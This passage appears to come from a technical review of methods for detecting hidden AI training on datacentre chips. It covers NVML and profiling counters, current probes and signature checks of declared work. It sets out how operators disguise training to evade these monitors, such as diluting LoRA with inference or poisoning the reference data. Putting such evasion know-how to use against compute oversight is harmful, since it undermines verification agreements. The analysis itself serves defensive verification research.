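Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the contest favours the defender, because a few examples of one kind of disguise make related ones much easier to detect, and because hiding a frontier run would be uneconomic. The cost argument is the stronger one for very large runs, because an operator who needs 60,000 chips for three months can't easily find eight times as many. It is much weaker for fine-tuning, which may need only a few chips for a day. The first argument rests on disguises and a defence designed by the same team, and the final round produced the worst held-out score. Rahman and Tajdari say that more rounds are needed to find out whether the classifier keeps improving or whether an operator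 with inside knowledge can always beat it.

The paper also gives only one false-alarm rate, not one for each round, although fitting a classifier to training that closely resembles inference can make it more likely to mistake real inference for training. Perhaps for this reason, Rahman and Tajdari collected more recordings of ordinary language-model inference after the fifth round.

### When training is rare

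Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4% of the windows their classifier flagged as training really were. This percentage depends on how common training was in the test, and their figures imply that it made up slightly more than half of the windows. A verifier watching a site that is supposed to do only inference would expect far less training.

Suppose 1% of windows come from training. Out of 10,000 windows, the classifier flags 99 of the 100 training windows and 303 (3.06%) of the other 9,900. Only 99 of the 402 flags, or about one in four, are correct. In general, the share of flags that are correct is πd / (πd + (1 − π)f), where π is the share of windows that come from training, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

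| Share of windows that are training | Correct flags per 10,000 windows | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |
| 10% | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 306 | 3% |

The classifier is equally accurate in every row. For 90% of flags to be correct when 1% of windows are training, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.11%, nearly 28 times lower. The verifier can reduce the rate by raising the threshold, and Rahman and Tajdari note that this doesn't require refitting the classifier. But they don't give the detection rate at a threshold that strict. They also expect a regulator looking for covert training to prefer a lower threshold that catches every run, which would produce even more false flags.

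Combining several windows greatly reduces false alarms if the errors are independent. Under the three-of-five rule in Kimpson's monitor, permitted work would then set off an alarm by chance in about one group in 3,700, while almost every group of training windows would still set one off. If 1% of 10,000 groups were training, there would be about 100 correct alarms and three false ones, raising the share of correct alarms from 25% to 97%.

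The errors are not independent, however. In the main test, each 30-second window began 15 seconds after the one before, so neighbouring windows shared half their readings. Even without overlap, five windows from one job record the same program, so the classifier will probably label them all the same way. Errors also depend strongly on the type of work. In the tests on disguises, the classifier caught every held-out example of nine families but fewer than half of another.

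In the extreme case, 3% of permitted jobs look like training all the time and the rest never do. The three-of-five rule then wouldn't help, because about 3% of the groups from permitted work would still set off alarms, and only one alarm in four would be correct. The true case is probably between this and full independence. Researchers could find out where by publishing the share of flagged windows for each permitted job, rather than one average for all of them.

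Clustered errors have one advantage for a verifier, who needs to investigate each job only once. In the earlier example of a 10,000-chip datacentre, 300 chips running something that looks like training could account for all 432,000 false flags a day, and they might be running only a few programs. The operator could explain each program, show its code or rerun it in front of an inspector. A dishonest operator would then have a good reason to make training look like a program the verifier has already cleared.

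Missed training windows cluster in the same way. If the classifier flagged 42.6% of the windows in every disguised LoRA run, an hour of recording (120 separate windows) would contain about 51 flags, compared with about four for typical permitted work, and the run would be obvious. But if it caught nearly every window of one variant and few of the other two, an operator using either of those two could keep training undetected for months. The 42.6% average is consistent with both cases.

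### Detailed profiling counters

Nvidia also makes Nsight Compute, a tool that gives much more detail than NVML. It measures individual kernels and records, for example, how many arithmetic operations each performed and how many bytes it loaded. Developers use it to find out why a program is slow.

Xu and colleagues (2026) used these counters to build a verification system for a different question, whether a company serving a model is running one of the size it claims. Their code is in sept-usc's *Wave*, along with data from an H100 and two consumer chips. The size of a matrix multiplication determines how much arithmetic and loading it needs, so the counter readings limit what the model's dimensions can be. The verifier searches for a model outside the permitted size that would produce the same readings, and the operator fails the check if one exists. In one set of tests, the researchers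 set the minimum size to 0.75 and then 1.25 times the real model's size, to see whether the system would accept the model in the first case and reject it in the second.

Rahman and Tajdari describe the system as identifying types of inference with 87% to 93% accuracy from 24 counters, and caution that the result is not directly comparable with their own. The main practical difference is speed, because they cite an overhead of 1,200% to 5,300% for the profiling, which makes a program take 13 to 54 times as long.

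A verifier could reduce this overhead by profiling only a small sample of jobs. Profiling one job in a thousand would add between 1.2% and 5.3% to the total computing time, although an operator might notice which jobs were running slowly and behave honestly only on those. The counters might also provide more direct evidence of training than NVML does. A training step performs three matrix multiplications of about the same size for each weight matrix, while inference performs one, and a record of every kernel should show the difference. No published experiment appears to have tested this.

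Rahman is adding sensors outside the chip, including microphones, magnetic sensors and a thermal camera, because an evader could feed false readings into the chip's counters (Manifund funding proposal, *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*).

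## Classifiers trained on current measured outside the chip

A sensor on a chip's power cable produces readings that never pass through the operator's software. In September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp published a test of such a sensor on one Nvidia H200 NVL datacentre chip. They recorded its current during training, inference and other work, fitted a classifier to the recordings, and tried to disguise training as inference.

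Earlier researchers had mostly used such signals to spy on computers. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), Maia and colleagues used a three-dollar magnetic sensor on a GPU's power cable to work out the layout of the neural network the GPU was running. Others used magnetic leakage to detect secret cryptocurrency mining, or power readings to identify jobs on supercomputers. Kimpson notes that the supercomputer studies assumed the operator had nothing to hide.

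### What the probe measures

A Rogowski probe is a flexible coil of wire that wraps around a cable, so nobody has to cut the cable to fit it. When the current I in the cable changes, the changing magnetic field produces a voltage in the coil proportional to dI/dt, the current's rate of change. An integrator circuit adds up this voltage over time to recover the current. The coil has no iron core, so large currents don't distort its readings.

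The probe senses the rate of change of current, dI/dt, which is zero whether a chip draws a constant 10 amps or a constant 40. An integrator can recover the current level from dI/dt, but one that tracked the level indefinitely would also accumulate every small error, so real integrators let slow changes fade. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe responds to frequencies between 34 hertz and 30 megahertz. If the current jumped from 10 to 40 amps and stayed there, the probe would register the jump, but its reading would fall almost to zero within about 20 milliseconds.

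A step in a large training run can last several seconds, so its rhythm is too slow for this probe to record directly. But a working chip's current also fluctuates much faster, and the strength of these fluctuations differs between phases of a training step. Gargiulo and Kulp divide each recording into 2-millisecond frames and calculate the strength in each frame as a root mean square (the square root of the average squared reading). The resulting series, called the envelope, rises and falls with the training step. A dip means that the fluctuations have weakened. The average current probably falls as well, but the probe cannot confirm it.

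Without the current level, a verifier can't calculate the total energy the chip used, which is needed to put an upper limit on hidden training. The probe also misses any current the card draws through its motherboard slot, as Kimpson points out about a later experiment with the same kind of probe.

### The recordings

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 recordings of ordinary work and 680 of disguised training. Each lasts five seconds and contains about 50 million samples.

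| Work | Recordings | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 170 | 17 models, ten recordings each |
| LoRA | 170 | The same models |
| Gradient accumulation | 170 | The same models, with several small batches before each update |
| Inference | 170 | The same models |
| Non-AI work | 250 | 25 programs, such as sorting, copying memory and an idle chip |
| Disguised training | 680 | Four disguises of each of the 17 models |

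The models are open-weight, have 4 to 21 billion parameters, and include Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Gargiulo and Kulp reloaded the model before every recording, so the classifier could not pick up on anything left over from the previous job.

The recordings total only about two and a quarter hours, and the conditions were simple. Each program ran alone in a continuous loop, and the models processed texts of 512 tokens. The inference recordings appear to contain repeated forward passes with no decoding, so they are closer to prefill than to a chatbot's normal work. Prefill is a reasonable hard test because it is the part of inference that most resembles training, but a verifier would also need to know how the classifier handles a server that switches between prefill and decode. Most of the non-AI programs repeat a single operation, such as one kind of matrix multiplication,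 so they are much simpler than real scientific programs.

Every training recording contains at least one complete optimizer update. For gradient accumulation, Gargiulo and Kulp chose the number of small batches so that a full cycle would fit into five seconds whenever the recording began. This is reasonable for testing whether an update is recognisable, but a verifier can't arrange it. One training step of Llama 3.1 405B takes 6.2 seconds by Scher and Thiergart's figures, so about a fifth of five-second recordings started at random moments would contain no update. Longer or repeated recordings would solve this for a run that continues for weeks.

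### The dip during the optimizer update

The envelope stays fairly flat during the forward and backward passes and dips briefly during the optimizer update. Gargiulo and Kulp attribute the dip to memory bandwidth, which limits how fast the update runs. They recorded only current, so they inferred this explanation from how the chip works rather than from measurements of memory traffic.

Memory bandwidth probably doesn't explain the whole dip for LoRA. In the earlier 7-billion-weight LoRA example, the update writes about 235 megabytes and reads about as much, which an H200 can do in roughly a tenth of a millisecond. Yet Gargiulo and Kulp say the update in their disguised LoRA recordings takes about 1% of the five seconds, or 50 milliseconds. Their LoRA settings may have been larger, but hardly 500 times larger. Much of the dip may come from the software, which has to start many small operations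 one after another while the tensor units wait. If so, the dip's length depends on how the developer wrote the update, and a classifier fitted to one implementation might do worse on another.

The common recipe for full fine-tuning needs 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 336 gigabytes for the largest of the models. The H200 NVL has 141 gigabytes, so by this arithmetic 11 of the 17 models would not fit. Gargiulo and Kulp must therefore have used a recipe that stores less for these models, or kept some of the data off the chip. A recipe that stores less also moves less data in each update, so the dip could be longer in an ordinary run than in these recordings, which would make detection easier.

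The signal is also slow by the standards of electronics. In every phase of the work, frequencies below 20 kilohertz carried at least 98.5% of the signal's power, and the phases differed most below 200 hertz. Kimpson, using the same type of chip and probe, found that 99.3% of the variation in a training recording lay below 20 kilohertz.

A verifier can therefore sample much more slowly, which lowers the cost. Sampling captures frequencies up to half the sampling rate, so about 40,000 samples a second should be enough. Gargiulo and Kulp checked this by downsampling their recordings. Accuracy was 96.6% at the full rate of nearly ten million samples a second and 94.6% at about 38,000, although it fell to 92.1% at an intermediate rate. At two bytes per sample, the full rate produces about 1.7 terabytes per chip per day, and the lowest rate about 6.6 gigabytes. The test covered only ordinary workloads,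 so it doesn't show whether slow sampling would also detect disguised training.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar models

The classifier is a two-stage random forest, like Rahman and Tajdari's. It uses 30 features, none of which depends on the signal's overall strength. Twenty-two describe the spectrum, including the share of power in each of 14 frequency bands. The other eight mostly describe the envelope, for example how regularly it repeats and how much of the time it is quiet.

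Gargiulo and Kulp divided the models into five groups and tested the classifier on each group after fitting it to the other four, so it was never tested on a model used to fit it. It labelled 97% of the recordings correctly. Because 510 of the 930 recordings were of training, labelling every recording "training" would have been 55% accurate. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore also report a macro-averaged F1 score, which gives the three classes (training, inference and non-AI work) equal weight.

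For each class, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of recordings labeled as that class that belong to it, and R is the share of the class's recordings that the classifier labels correctly. The classifier's macro F1 was 0.955, while a program that always answered "training" would score 0.24.

The paper reports accuracy and macro F1 but not the false-alarm rate, which is the share of inference recordings labelled as training. At 96.6% accuracy, the classifier made about 32 errors in 930 recordings. If all 32 were inference recordings labelled as training, the macro F1 would be 0.955 and the false-alarm rate would be 32/170, or 19%. If all 32 were training recordings labelled as inference, the macro F1 would be 0.961 and the false-alarm rate would be zero. The two F1 scores are too close to show which kind of error was more common, which matters to a regulator who has to follow up each alarm.

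Kimpson reran the analysis on the published recordings, using 25 similar features and 200,000 samples a second, and got lower scores, with an accuracy of 91% and a macro F1 of 0.891. The slower sampling probably explains only part of the gap, since Gargiulo and Kulp reached 0.930 at about 153,000 samples a second. The rest may come from different features or details of the fitting, which suggests that the 0.955 depends somewhat on choices that another team would make differently.

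### Disguised training and its cost

Gargiulo and Kulp then tested four ways to disguise training: breaking up the optimizer update, slowing the chip down, diluting training with decoy inference, and diluting LoRA with decoy inference. The table gives the share of disguised recordings that the classifier labelled as training. The ranges are 95% intervals reflecting variation among the 17 models.

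| Training | Classifier fitted only to ordinary work | Disguise left out of fitting | Model left out of fitting | Training speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not disguised | 94–100% | 100% | 100% | none |
| Update broken up | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Slowed down | 74–92% | 100% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Diluted | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% | 48–56% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% | 34–69% |

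When a disguise was left out of the fitting, the classifier still caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises. For the fourth, diluted LoRA, the interval on the detection rate runs from about half to nearly nine-tenths. The classifier did much better on diluted LoRA when its fitting data included that disguise on other models. Gargiulo and Kulp conclude that an unfamiliar disguise is a bigger problem than an unfamiliar model. A verifier with limited time should therefore probably record more kinds of disguise before more models.

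The held-out test is somewhat generous to the classifier, because two of the four disguises use dilution. When the researchers left out diluted LoRA, the classifier had still been trained on diluted full fine-tuning and ordinary LoRA. Similarly, when they left out diluted full fine-tuning, it had still been trained on diluted LoRA. An operator might evade the classifier more often with a disguise unlike any in the recordings, and Gargiulo and Kulp describe their set of disguises as limited.

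Gargiulo and Kulp's slowdown figures are more useful than those from the counter experiment, which did not include measured slowdowns. On four of the models, they compared the speed of disguised training with that of ordinary full fine-tuning. Disguising the training reduced tokens per second by 28.1% to 69.3%. To finish in the same time, an operator would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips, so a run that would otherwise take 60,000 chips would take between 83,000 and 195,000.

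Disguising training may slow it less on larger models. Breaking up the update reduced training speed by 56% on the smallest of the four models, which has 4 billion weights, and by 28% on the largest, which has 21 billion. The loss from diluted LoRA fell from 69% to 34%. Four models are too few to establish a trend, especially since the largest is the only mixture-of-experts model among them, but a regulator shouldn't assume that a frontier developer would lose as much speed as the smallest model did. The LoRA figures also understate the loss for someone who wanted to use LoRA anyway, because they compare diluted LoRA with full fine-tuning, which is normally much slower than undisguised LoRA.

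### A rule for finding brief dips

The forest misses diluted LoRA because it calculates its features over the whole five seconds, and a 50-millisecond update hardly changes them. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a "rescue rule", which checks for a single brief dip, but only in recordings that the forest has labelled as inference.

The rule uses a finer envelope, with half-millisecond frames, and averages it over every 20-millisecond stretch. The depth of the dip is 1 − m/M, where m is the lowest of these averages and M is the median of the envelope. If the fluctuations are usually 5 amps strong and fall to 1.6 amps for 20 milliseconds, the depth is 1 − 1.6/5 = 0.68, which is about the typical depth in the diluted LoRA recordings.

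An idle chip is quiet too, so the rule also requires more than half of the power during the dip to lie below 10 kilohertz. An optimizer update meets this condition, but an idle chip doesn't, because its remaining signal is mostly high-frequency noise and a tone at 500 kilohertz. If a recording meets both conditions, the rule changes its label to training.

With this rule, detection of diluted LoRA rose to between 98% and 100%, even when the forest wasn't fitted on that disguise. But Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule after seeing which disguise the forest missed. They set its depth threshold using only ordinary recordings, which helps, but the result still doesn't show how well the rule would detect a disguise they hadn't foreseen. They also didn't test a disguise designed to get past the rule.

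The rule also raises false alarms. Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold, 0.32 for this version of the classifier, just high enough that the rule relabelled none of the ordinary recordings the forest had cleared. When they set it on some of the ordinary recordings and tested it on the rest, the false-alarm rate rose by 2.5 percentage points. If 1% of a site's recordings came from training, the classifier would catch about 98 of the 100 training recordings in every 10,000, and the rule alone would add nearly 250 false alarms. At most 28% of the alarms would be correct, even if the forest raised no false alarms.

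The figure could be worse for a real server. Decode waits on memory much as the optimizer update does, so a server that interrupts a run of prefills with a few dozen milliseconds of decode might produce a similar dip. The 2.5 points don't cover this case because the recordings seem to include no decoding. A verifier could look for dips that recur at regular intervals, which would fit training better than customer traffic, but this would need recordings longer than five seconds.

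### One card in one machine

All 1,610 recordings come from a single card, so they test the classifier on new models and some new disguises, but not on new hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp find it encouraging that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier worked on chip models it was not trained on. That result may not hold for fast current readings, because each card has its own circuits for converting and smoothing power, which probably shape the fluctuations that reach the cable.

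The H200 NVL is also convenient for this kind of measurement because it is a separate card with its own power cable. In most large training clusters, Nvidia's chips sit on a shared board that powers them without a separate cable to each. A probe on the board's supply would measure the combined current of several chips. In ordinary training the chips would update at the same time, so the dip might still be visible, but if some were training and others serving, there would be no reason to expect them to be synchronized. The experiment didn't test either case. Kimpson later applied these classifiers to recordings of a different model, but still on the same type of card.

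### The probe and the counters compared

Gargiulo and Kulp compare their results with those of Rahman and Tajdari, whose classifier detected 42.6% of training in its hardest case, LoRA mixed with inference. Their own forest classifier detected 48% to 88% of diluted LoRA from five seconds of recording, while Rahman and Tajdari's needed 15 to 60. Gargiulo and Kulp conclude that the faster probe seems to make it much harder to disguise training this way.

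The comparison favours the probe because it was tested against weaker evasion. Rahman and Tajdari's LoRA evader knew the classifier, whereas Gargiulo and Kulp don't appear to have tuned their disguises against their own detector. Gargiulo and Kulp's 48% to 88% also comes from four disguises, which cover a much narrower range than the 20 families in the counter experiment.

There is still a good physical reason to expect the probe to have an advantage. If a 50-millisecond update halved a chip's power draw, a one-second average would fall by only 2.5%, which ordinary variation could easily hide. The probe takes hundreds of thousands of samples during the same dip. However, Gargiulo and Kulp's figures suggest that a verifier needs only some of that speed, since most of the signal lies at low frequencies. They say that Nvidia's counters refresh tens of times a second, whereas Rahman and Tajdari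 read them only once a second. Reading the counters faster might recover part of the advantage without a probe, at least where the verifier can trust the counters.

The two experiments used different chips, models and disguises, so they can't show how much the probe adds. A direct test would run disguised jobs on one set of chips and record the counters and the current at the same time. It would also show whether the probe and the counters make different mistakes. Gargiulo and Kulp suggest combining them, but a verifier would gain little from having both if they missed the same LoRA runs.

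## Checking a chip against its declared work

The classifiers in the last two sections learn to recognize training from examples, and they did worst on disguises missing from those examples. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart proposed that a verifier could instead check whether a recording looks like the work the operator has declared, which needs no examples of forbidden work. This should also be harder to get around, because hidden training would have to resemble particular permitted programs, not just look unlike ordinary training.

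### Signatures of permitted work

Under this scheme, the operator runs its usual permitted workloads, such as inference on its most popular models, while inspectors read the code and record power draw and network traffic as signatures. The inspectors then give up access to the code and compare new readings with the signatures. If the readings differ too much, the inspectors look at the code again to find out whether the operator has broken the agreement or just changed its software.

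Scher and Thiergart had two worries about the default approach, in which one country fits a classifier on its own chips and applies it to another country's. First, the other country may use different models, software or even chips. Second, it can run any code it likes, so it could probably imitate inference with modest overhead. Recording signatures on the operator's own machines largely removes the first problem, and a cheating operator would have a much narrower range of signatures to imitate.

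This method requires the operator to show inspectors some of its most sensitive code. Scher and Thiergart think power readings depend little on what a model's users ask about, so inspectors could take readings while the model answers questions about sport and never see its work on national security. Even so, inspectors might have to live on site with restricted contact with their own country, and the operator would have to show them the code again whenever it introduced a new type of workload. Kimpson describes a variant from Baker and colleagues in which the verifier records the signatures on its own hardware, but those signatures would also have to be valid for the operator's chips.

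Scher and Thiergart thought the scheme could be ready within two years. They did not know how stable a signature would be over time or how narrowly inspectors would have to define a workload. For example, one signature might cover the same model running on 16 chips and on 128, or each might need its own.

### Kimpson's recordings

In November 2026 Kimpson published a test of the idea on a single H200 NVL, using the same kind of current probe as Gargiulo and Kulp. The test recorded 23.4 hours over 62 runs. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded five seconds at a time, whereas Kimpson recorded continuously, so training could start and stop within a recording as it might on a real server. All the AI work used Kimpson's small model of 168 million weights.

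The operator in this experiment declares three kinds of work: decode, prefill and idle time. Kimpson divided the recordings of this work by date and cut them into five-second windows.

| Recordings of declared work | Decode windows | Prefill windows | Idle windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier days, for fitting the detector | 340 | 170 | 170 |
| Test day | 340 | none | 5,994 |
| Day after the test, for setting the alarm threshold | 170 | none | 170 |

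Kimpson also disguised training in five ways: alternating it with inference, running it alongside inference, varying its timing, padding it, and lowering the chip's power limit. The paper does not report how much these disguises slowed training.

### How the forest scores a window

The detector is an isolation forest, a method Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced in 2008. It needs examples of only one class, here declared work. Each of its 500 trees takes a random sample of the fitting windows and splits it repeatedly, choosing a feature and a cut-off at random each time. Unusual windows take fewer splits to separate from the rest than typical ones do.

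To score a new window, the software follows it down every tree and averages the number of splits, h. The score is 2^(−h/c), where c is the average number of splits expected for a sample of that size. Kimpson used the standard settings, which sample 256 windows per tree and make c about 10.2. A window that takes 10.2 splits scores 0.5, one that takes 14 scores about 0.39, and one that takes 5 scores about 0.71. A high score therefore means that the window is unlike the declared work. (The software stops each tree after eight splits and estimates the rest.)

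Kimpson describes each window by 25 features adapted from those of Gargiulo and Kulp, who chose theirs to separate training from inference. A verifier looking for any departure from a declaration might want different features. The experiment doesn't test this, because it includes no inference on a second, undeclared model.

Kimpson set the alarm threshold at 0.629 so that 17 (5%) of the 340 windows recorded the day after the test scored above it. Nearly all of the 17 were idle windows, so idle time largely determined the threshold. This is a little worrying because the idle recordings are also the least reliable. Kimpson's digitiser had no filter to remove frequencies too high for it to capture, which then appear as false lower ones. On an idle chip, where the current is small, the false signal could be up to 13 times as strong as the real one. Kimpson says that different equipment could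 move the threshold.

### Detection of hidden training

The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows in every group of disguised training, including all of those in which training ran alongside inference. Kimpson had fitted the check without any recordings of training. But these windows come from the development recordings, which Kimpson scored before turning to the test day, so this was not strictly a held-out test.

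In a stricter trial on the test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, each 5.1 to 240 seconds long, within declared inference and ran the check as a continuous monitor that scored a new window every second. An alarm started under the three-of-five rule and ended after five unflagged windows in a row. The recordings cut off four episodes, and the monitor detected all the other 188.

The median delay between the first training step and the alarm was 3.0 seconds. This is close to the fastest the rule allows, since three windows have to end after training begins. The median leaves out 47 episodes that started while an alarm was already on. These overlaps probably happened because alarms last several seconds longer than the training that triggers them. Kimpson counts these episodes as detected, which seems fair because a real verifier would already be investigating. All 188 episodes used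 one class of disguise, alternating training with inference. Kimpson recorded no training running at the same time as inference on the test day.

The detector's margin was thin. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The best-hidden run with training alongside inference had a lowest score of 0.658, only 0.029 above the threshold, or about two-thirds of a split in the forest. The threshold ranged from 0.545 to 0.641 when Kimpson resampled the recordings used to set it, and even the highest value was just low enough to catch that run.

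### One alarm in 8.8 hours

During 8.8 hours of declared work on the test day, the monitor raised one false alarm. The alarm came during idle time, which made up 8.35 of those hours, and only 0.475 hours were decode. The test day included no declared prefill, the kind of inference that most resembles training. In the development recordings the check flagged only one of 170 prefill windows, but Kimpson had fitted it to those same windows.

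Half an hour without an alarm is weak evidence. If alarms occur independently, it is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour at 95% confidence. To show that a decoding chip sets off fewer than one false alarm a month, a verifier would need about three months (2,160 hours) of recordings from one chip with no alarms. Even the idle rate would be a problem at scale, since one alarm every 8.35 hours per chip comes to about 1,200 an hour across 10,000 idle chips.

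The results do not depend much on Kimpson's choice of settings. The monitor still caught all 188 episodes with thresholds that falsely flagged anywhere from 1% to 10% of the declared windows, and with alarm rules requiring anywhere from two flagged windows in three to five in five. None of these settings gave more than two false alarms on decode or four on idle time.

### Loud and silent failure

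The check depends on its reference, the recordings of declared work that a verifier uses to fit the forest and set the threshold. Kimpson changed the reference to see how the check would fail, and distinguished loud failures from silent ones. In a loud failure, the monitor raises alarms on declared work, so the verifier can see that something is wrong. In a silent failure, it misses hidden training and raises no alarms on declared work.

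| Used to fit the forest | Used to set the threshold | Threshold | Hidden episodes | Declared work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | 0.629 | All 188 caught | One false alarm, on idle |
| Decode | Decode | 0.569 | 164 of 188 began during an alarm | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Decode | Decode, idle | 0.786 | All 188 missed | No alarms |

The second row could result from an honest mistake, if an operator declared three kinds of work and the inspectors recorded only one. The forest then has no examples of idle time, so idle windows look anomalous and the alarm is almost always on. Similarly, when prefill was left out of the reference, the check flagged every prefill window. A verifier would soon notice the false alarms and record the missing work.

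The monitor in the third row appears to work but misses every hidden episode. The forest has no examples of idle time, so it still gives idle windows high scores, and these windows now make up half of those that set the threshold. The top 5% of scores all come from idle windows, which raises the threshold above the score of almost every window of training. Prefill is also missing from the fit, but the monitor raises no alarm on it, so leaving out idle time can hide other omissions.

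The check can also fail silently if its reference data includes training. Kimpson added 18 windows of ordinary training, 90 seconds' worth, to the 340 that set the threshold. Training then made up slightly more than 5% of the set, the threshold rose into the range of training scores, and detection of the best-hidden run fell to zero. When Kimpson instead added 50 training windows to the 680 used to fit the forest, the check treated full fine-tuning as normal and flagged none of a separate fine-tuning run, though it still flagged all of a LoRA run. The best-hidden run was harder to mask this way, and its median detection rate reached zero only after Kimpson added 1,000 windows, which made up 60% of the fitting data.

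These tests used training from Kimpson's own recordings, not training that an adversary had chosen, so a real operator could need smaller amounts.

### Protecting the reference

Kimpson's first recommendation is that the verifier witness the recording, under conditions in which the operator cannot train. The experiment did not need this safeguard because Kimpson ran all the reference workloads honestly. Scher and Thiergart found it unclear how much access inspectors would need to be sure that the code they read was the code on the chips. Kimpson compares the problem of getting a genuine recording to nuclear warhead verification, in which inspectors record the signature of one warhead and use it as a template for checking others. The hard part there is making sure that the template warhead is genuine.

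The reference should also span several sessions. In a side experiment, Kimpson built small references, each from about four minutes of a single decode run. On average, they flagged 11% of the rest of their own run and 29% of decode recorded on other days. The full reference, which draws on several days, flagged only 5 of 850 decode windows across all sessions. All five were the first window of a run, so they probably reflect the start of a job, and the three-of-five rule would ignore them.

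A verifier can expose some silent failures with a positive control, a run known to be training. The working monitor flagged 100% of such a run, and the blinded monitor in the table's third row flagged 0.17%, so a single control would have revealed the fault. But ordinary training is easy to flag because it differs so much from the declared work. With 18 training windows in the threshold set, the monitor still flagged at least 99.66% of ordinary training while it missed the best-hidden run completely. Kimpson therefore recommends controls that are as close to the declared work as the hidden training they stand for. The forest itself needs no examples of disguised training, so the signature check was supposed to spare the verifier from thinking up good disguises, but a verifier who follows this advice has to think them up anyway to test the forest.

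Kimpson also advises testing the monitor on declared workloads the verifier deliberately left out of the reference. The monitor should raise alarms on them, and if it doesn't, something in the threshold set is probably masking them.

The more models and types of chip a provider declares, the more reference data must be recorded. Kimpson's reference covers one small model on one chip and contains 1,020 windows, or 85 minutes. At that rate, a provider serving 20 models on three types of chip would need 85 hours of witnessed recording, and more whenever it changed its software. Kimpson did not test how the reference grows, or whether one forest could cover that many workloads without becoming too permissive. Scher and Thiergart expected a large share of AI chips to run a fairly small number of popular models, which would keep the task manageable. But even one model's load varies with its customers.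 Kimpson recorded prefill and decode as separate workloads, but a real server often switches between them within seconds.

### Published classifiers on the same recordings

Kimpson suggests that a classifier fitted elsewhere might screen reference recordings for hidden training, and tested two. Kimpson rebuilt both from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and recipe, and they were somewhat less accurate than the originals. One is fitted only to ordinary work, and the other also to disguised training. The table gives the share of Kimpson's windows that each classifier labelled as training.

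| Kimpson's recordings | Fitted to ordinary work | Also fitted to disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 100% |
| Declared decode | 0% | 0% |
| Declared prefill | 2.4% | 100% |
| Best-hidden run alongside inference | 0% | 100% |
| Two other runs alongside inference | 100% | 100% |

Neither classifier would be safe to rely on. The first misses one hidden run entirely, and the second labels an honest operator's chips as training whenever they read prompts. These false alarms are surprising, because Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings consist of prefill-style passes, so both classifiers had plenty of similar examples. Three of the four disguises in their recordings mix training with inference, and fitting a classifier to them may have led it to label some inference as training. The cause is uncertain, because the two experiments also sampled and filtered the current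 differently and used models that differed in size by a factor of at least 20.

Averaging over all the declared inference windows would have hidden the problem, because decode made up five-sixths of them. The second classifier therefore flagged 16.7% of the windows overall, within the 20% limit Kimpson had set as acceptable.

The card does not explain these failures. Kimpson recorded 300 new traces with the same chip and probe, following Gargiulo and Kulp's design, and fitted another classifier to them. With its threshold set on the declared work, this classifier detected only 0.6% of the best-hidden run and flagged every prefill window in the development recordings.

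A classifier did much better when Kimpson fitted it to the declared work and to examples of training from the main recordings. It caught all the training that ran alongside inference, even though Kimpson had not fitted it to that disguise, and it flagged 1.5% of decode windows on the test day, compared with 0.6% for the signature check. Its lowest detection rate was 76%, on one run with varied timing. A version fitted without any disguises also caught all of the best-hidden run, but flagged 5.3% of decode windows. Much of the signature check's advantage over the published classifiers therefore seems to come from recording the declared work on the chip under inspection, which helps a classifier too.

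The classifier's threshold was fragile, though, because a small change in the declared work could produce many false alarms. In the threshold set, 98.8% of the declared windows scored exactly zero, so the threshold was also zero. A single vote for training among the classifier's 500 trees was then enough to flag a window already classified as AI work.

### What an alarm means

A flag from the signature check means only that the chip is doing something unlike its declared work. On the test day, Kimpson also ran undeclared non-AI programs, and the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of that time, while the classifier raised no alarm. The monitor's alarms were correct because the programs were undeclared, but a regulator who cares only about training would have to separate such cases from training afterwards.

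The score does not separate ordinary training, hidden training and non-AI work, which all fall between 0.66 and 0.71. This is partly because, in an isolation forest, moving a feature further outside the range of the declared recordings does not change the window's path through the trees. Very strange work therefore scores about the same as slightly strange work.

An alarm also does not show that a model learned anything. Kimpson included a run that went through the training process but discarded every update, so the weights never changed. The check flagged every window of this run, as it did for training that kept its updates. This result alone does not prove that the two look alike, because the check flags almost anything undeclared. An alarm is therefore evidence of an undeclared process, which may resemble training, but a verifier would have to inspect the weights to find out whether they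 changed.

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, the system through which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material peacefully, citing the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). After an alarm, the verifier asks the operator for an explanation. The operator may have a good one, such as an error or a necessary change of plan, so the alarm alone doesn't establish that the operator has broken the agreement. *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, a technical report for the agency's safeguards programme, likewise describes anomalies as normally having innocent causes, with the resolution process determining which ones matter.

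The comparison also suggests that an agreement should require operators to declare every workload. Abnormal behaviour is hard to detect on most computer systems because the range of normal behaviour is open-ended. Kimpson points out that an agreement can limit that range to declared workloads, so that anything else is an anomaly by rule. Operators would then have to declare experiments, software tests and maintenance jobs as well as customer services, or expect questions about them.

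Each question could reveal some of the operator's secrets. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors may need to see sensitive data to clear an alarm, including data that the signature had allowed the operator to keep private. They leave open how much inspectors should see and how often inspectors could ask. If false alarms were common, inspectors would read the code so often that the operator would have little more secrecy than if it had given them permanent access.

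## Simulated power readings for a whole datacentre

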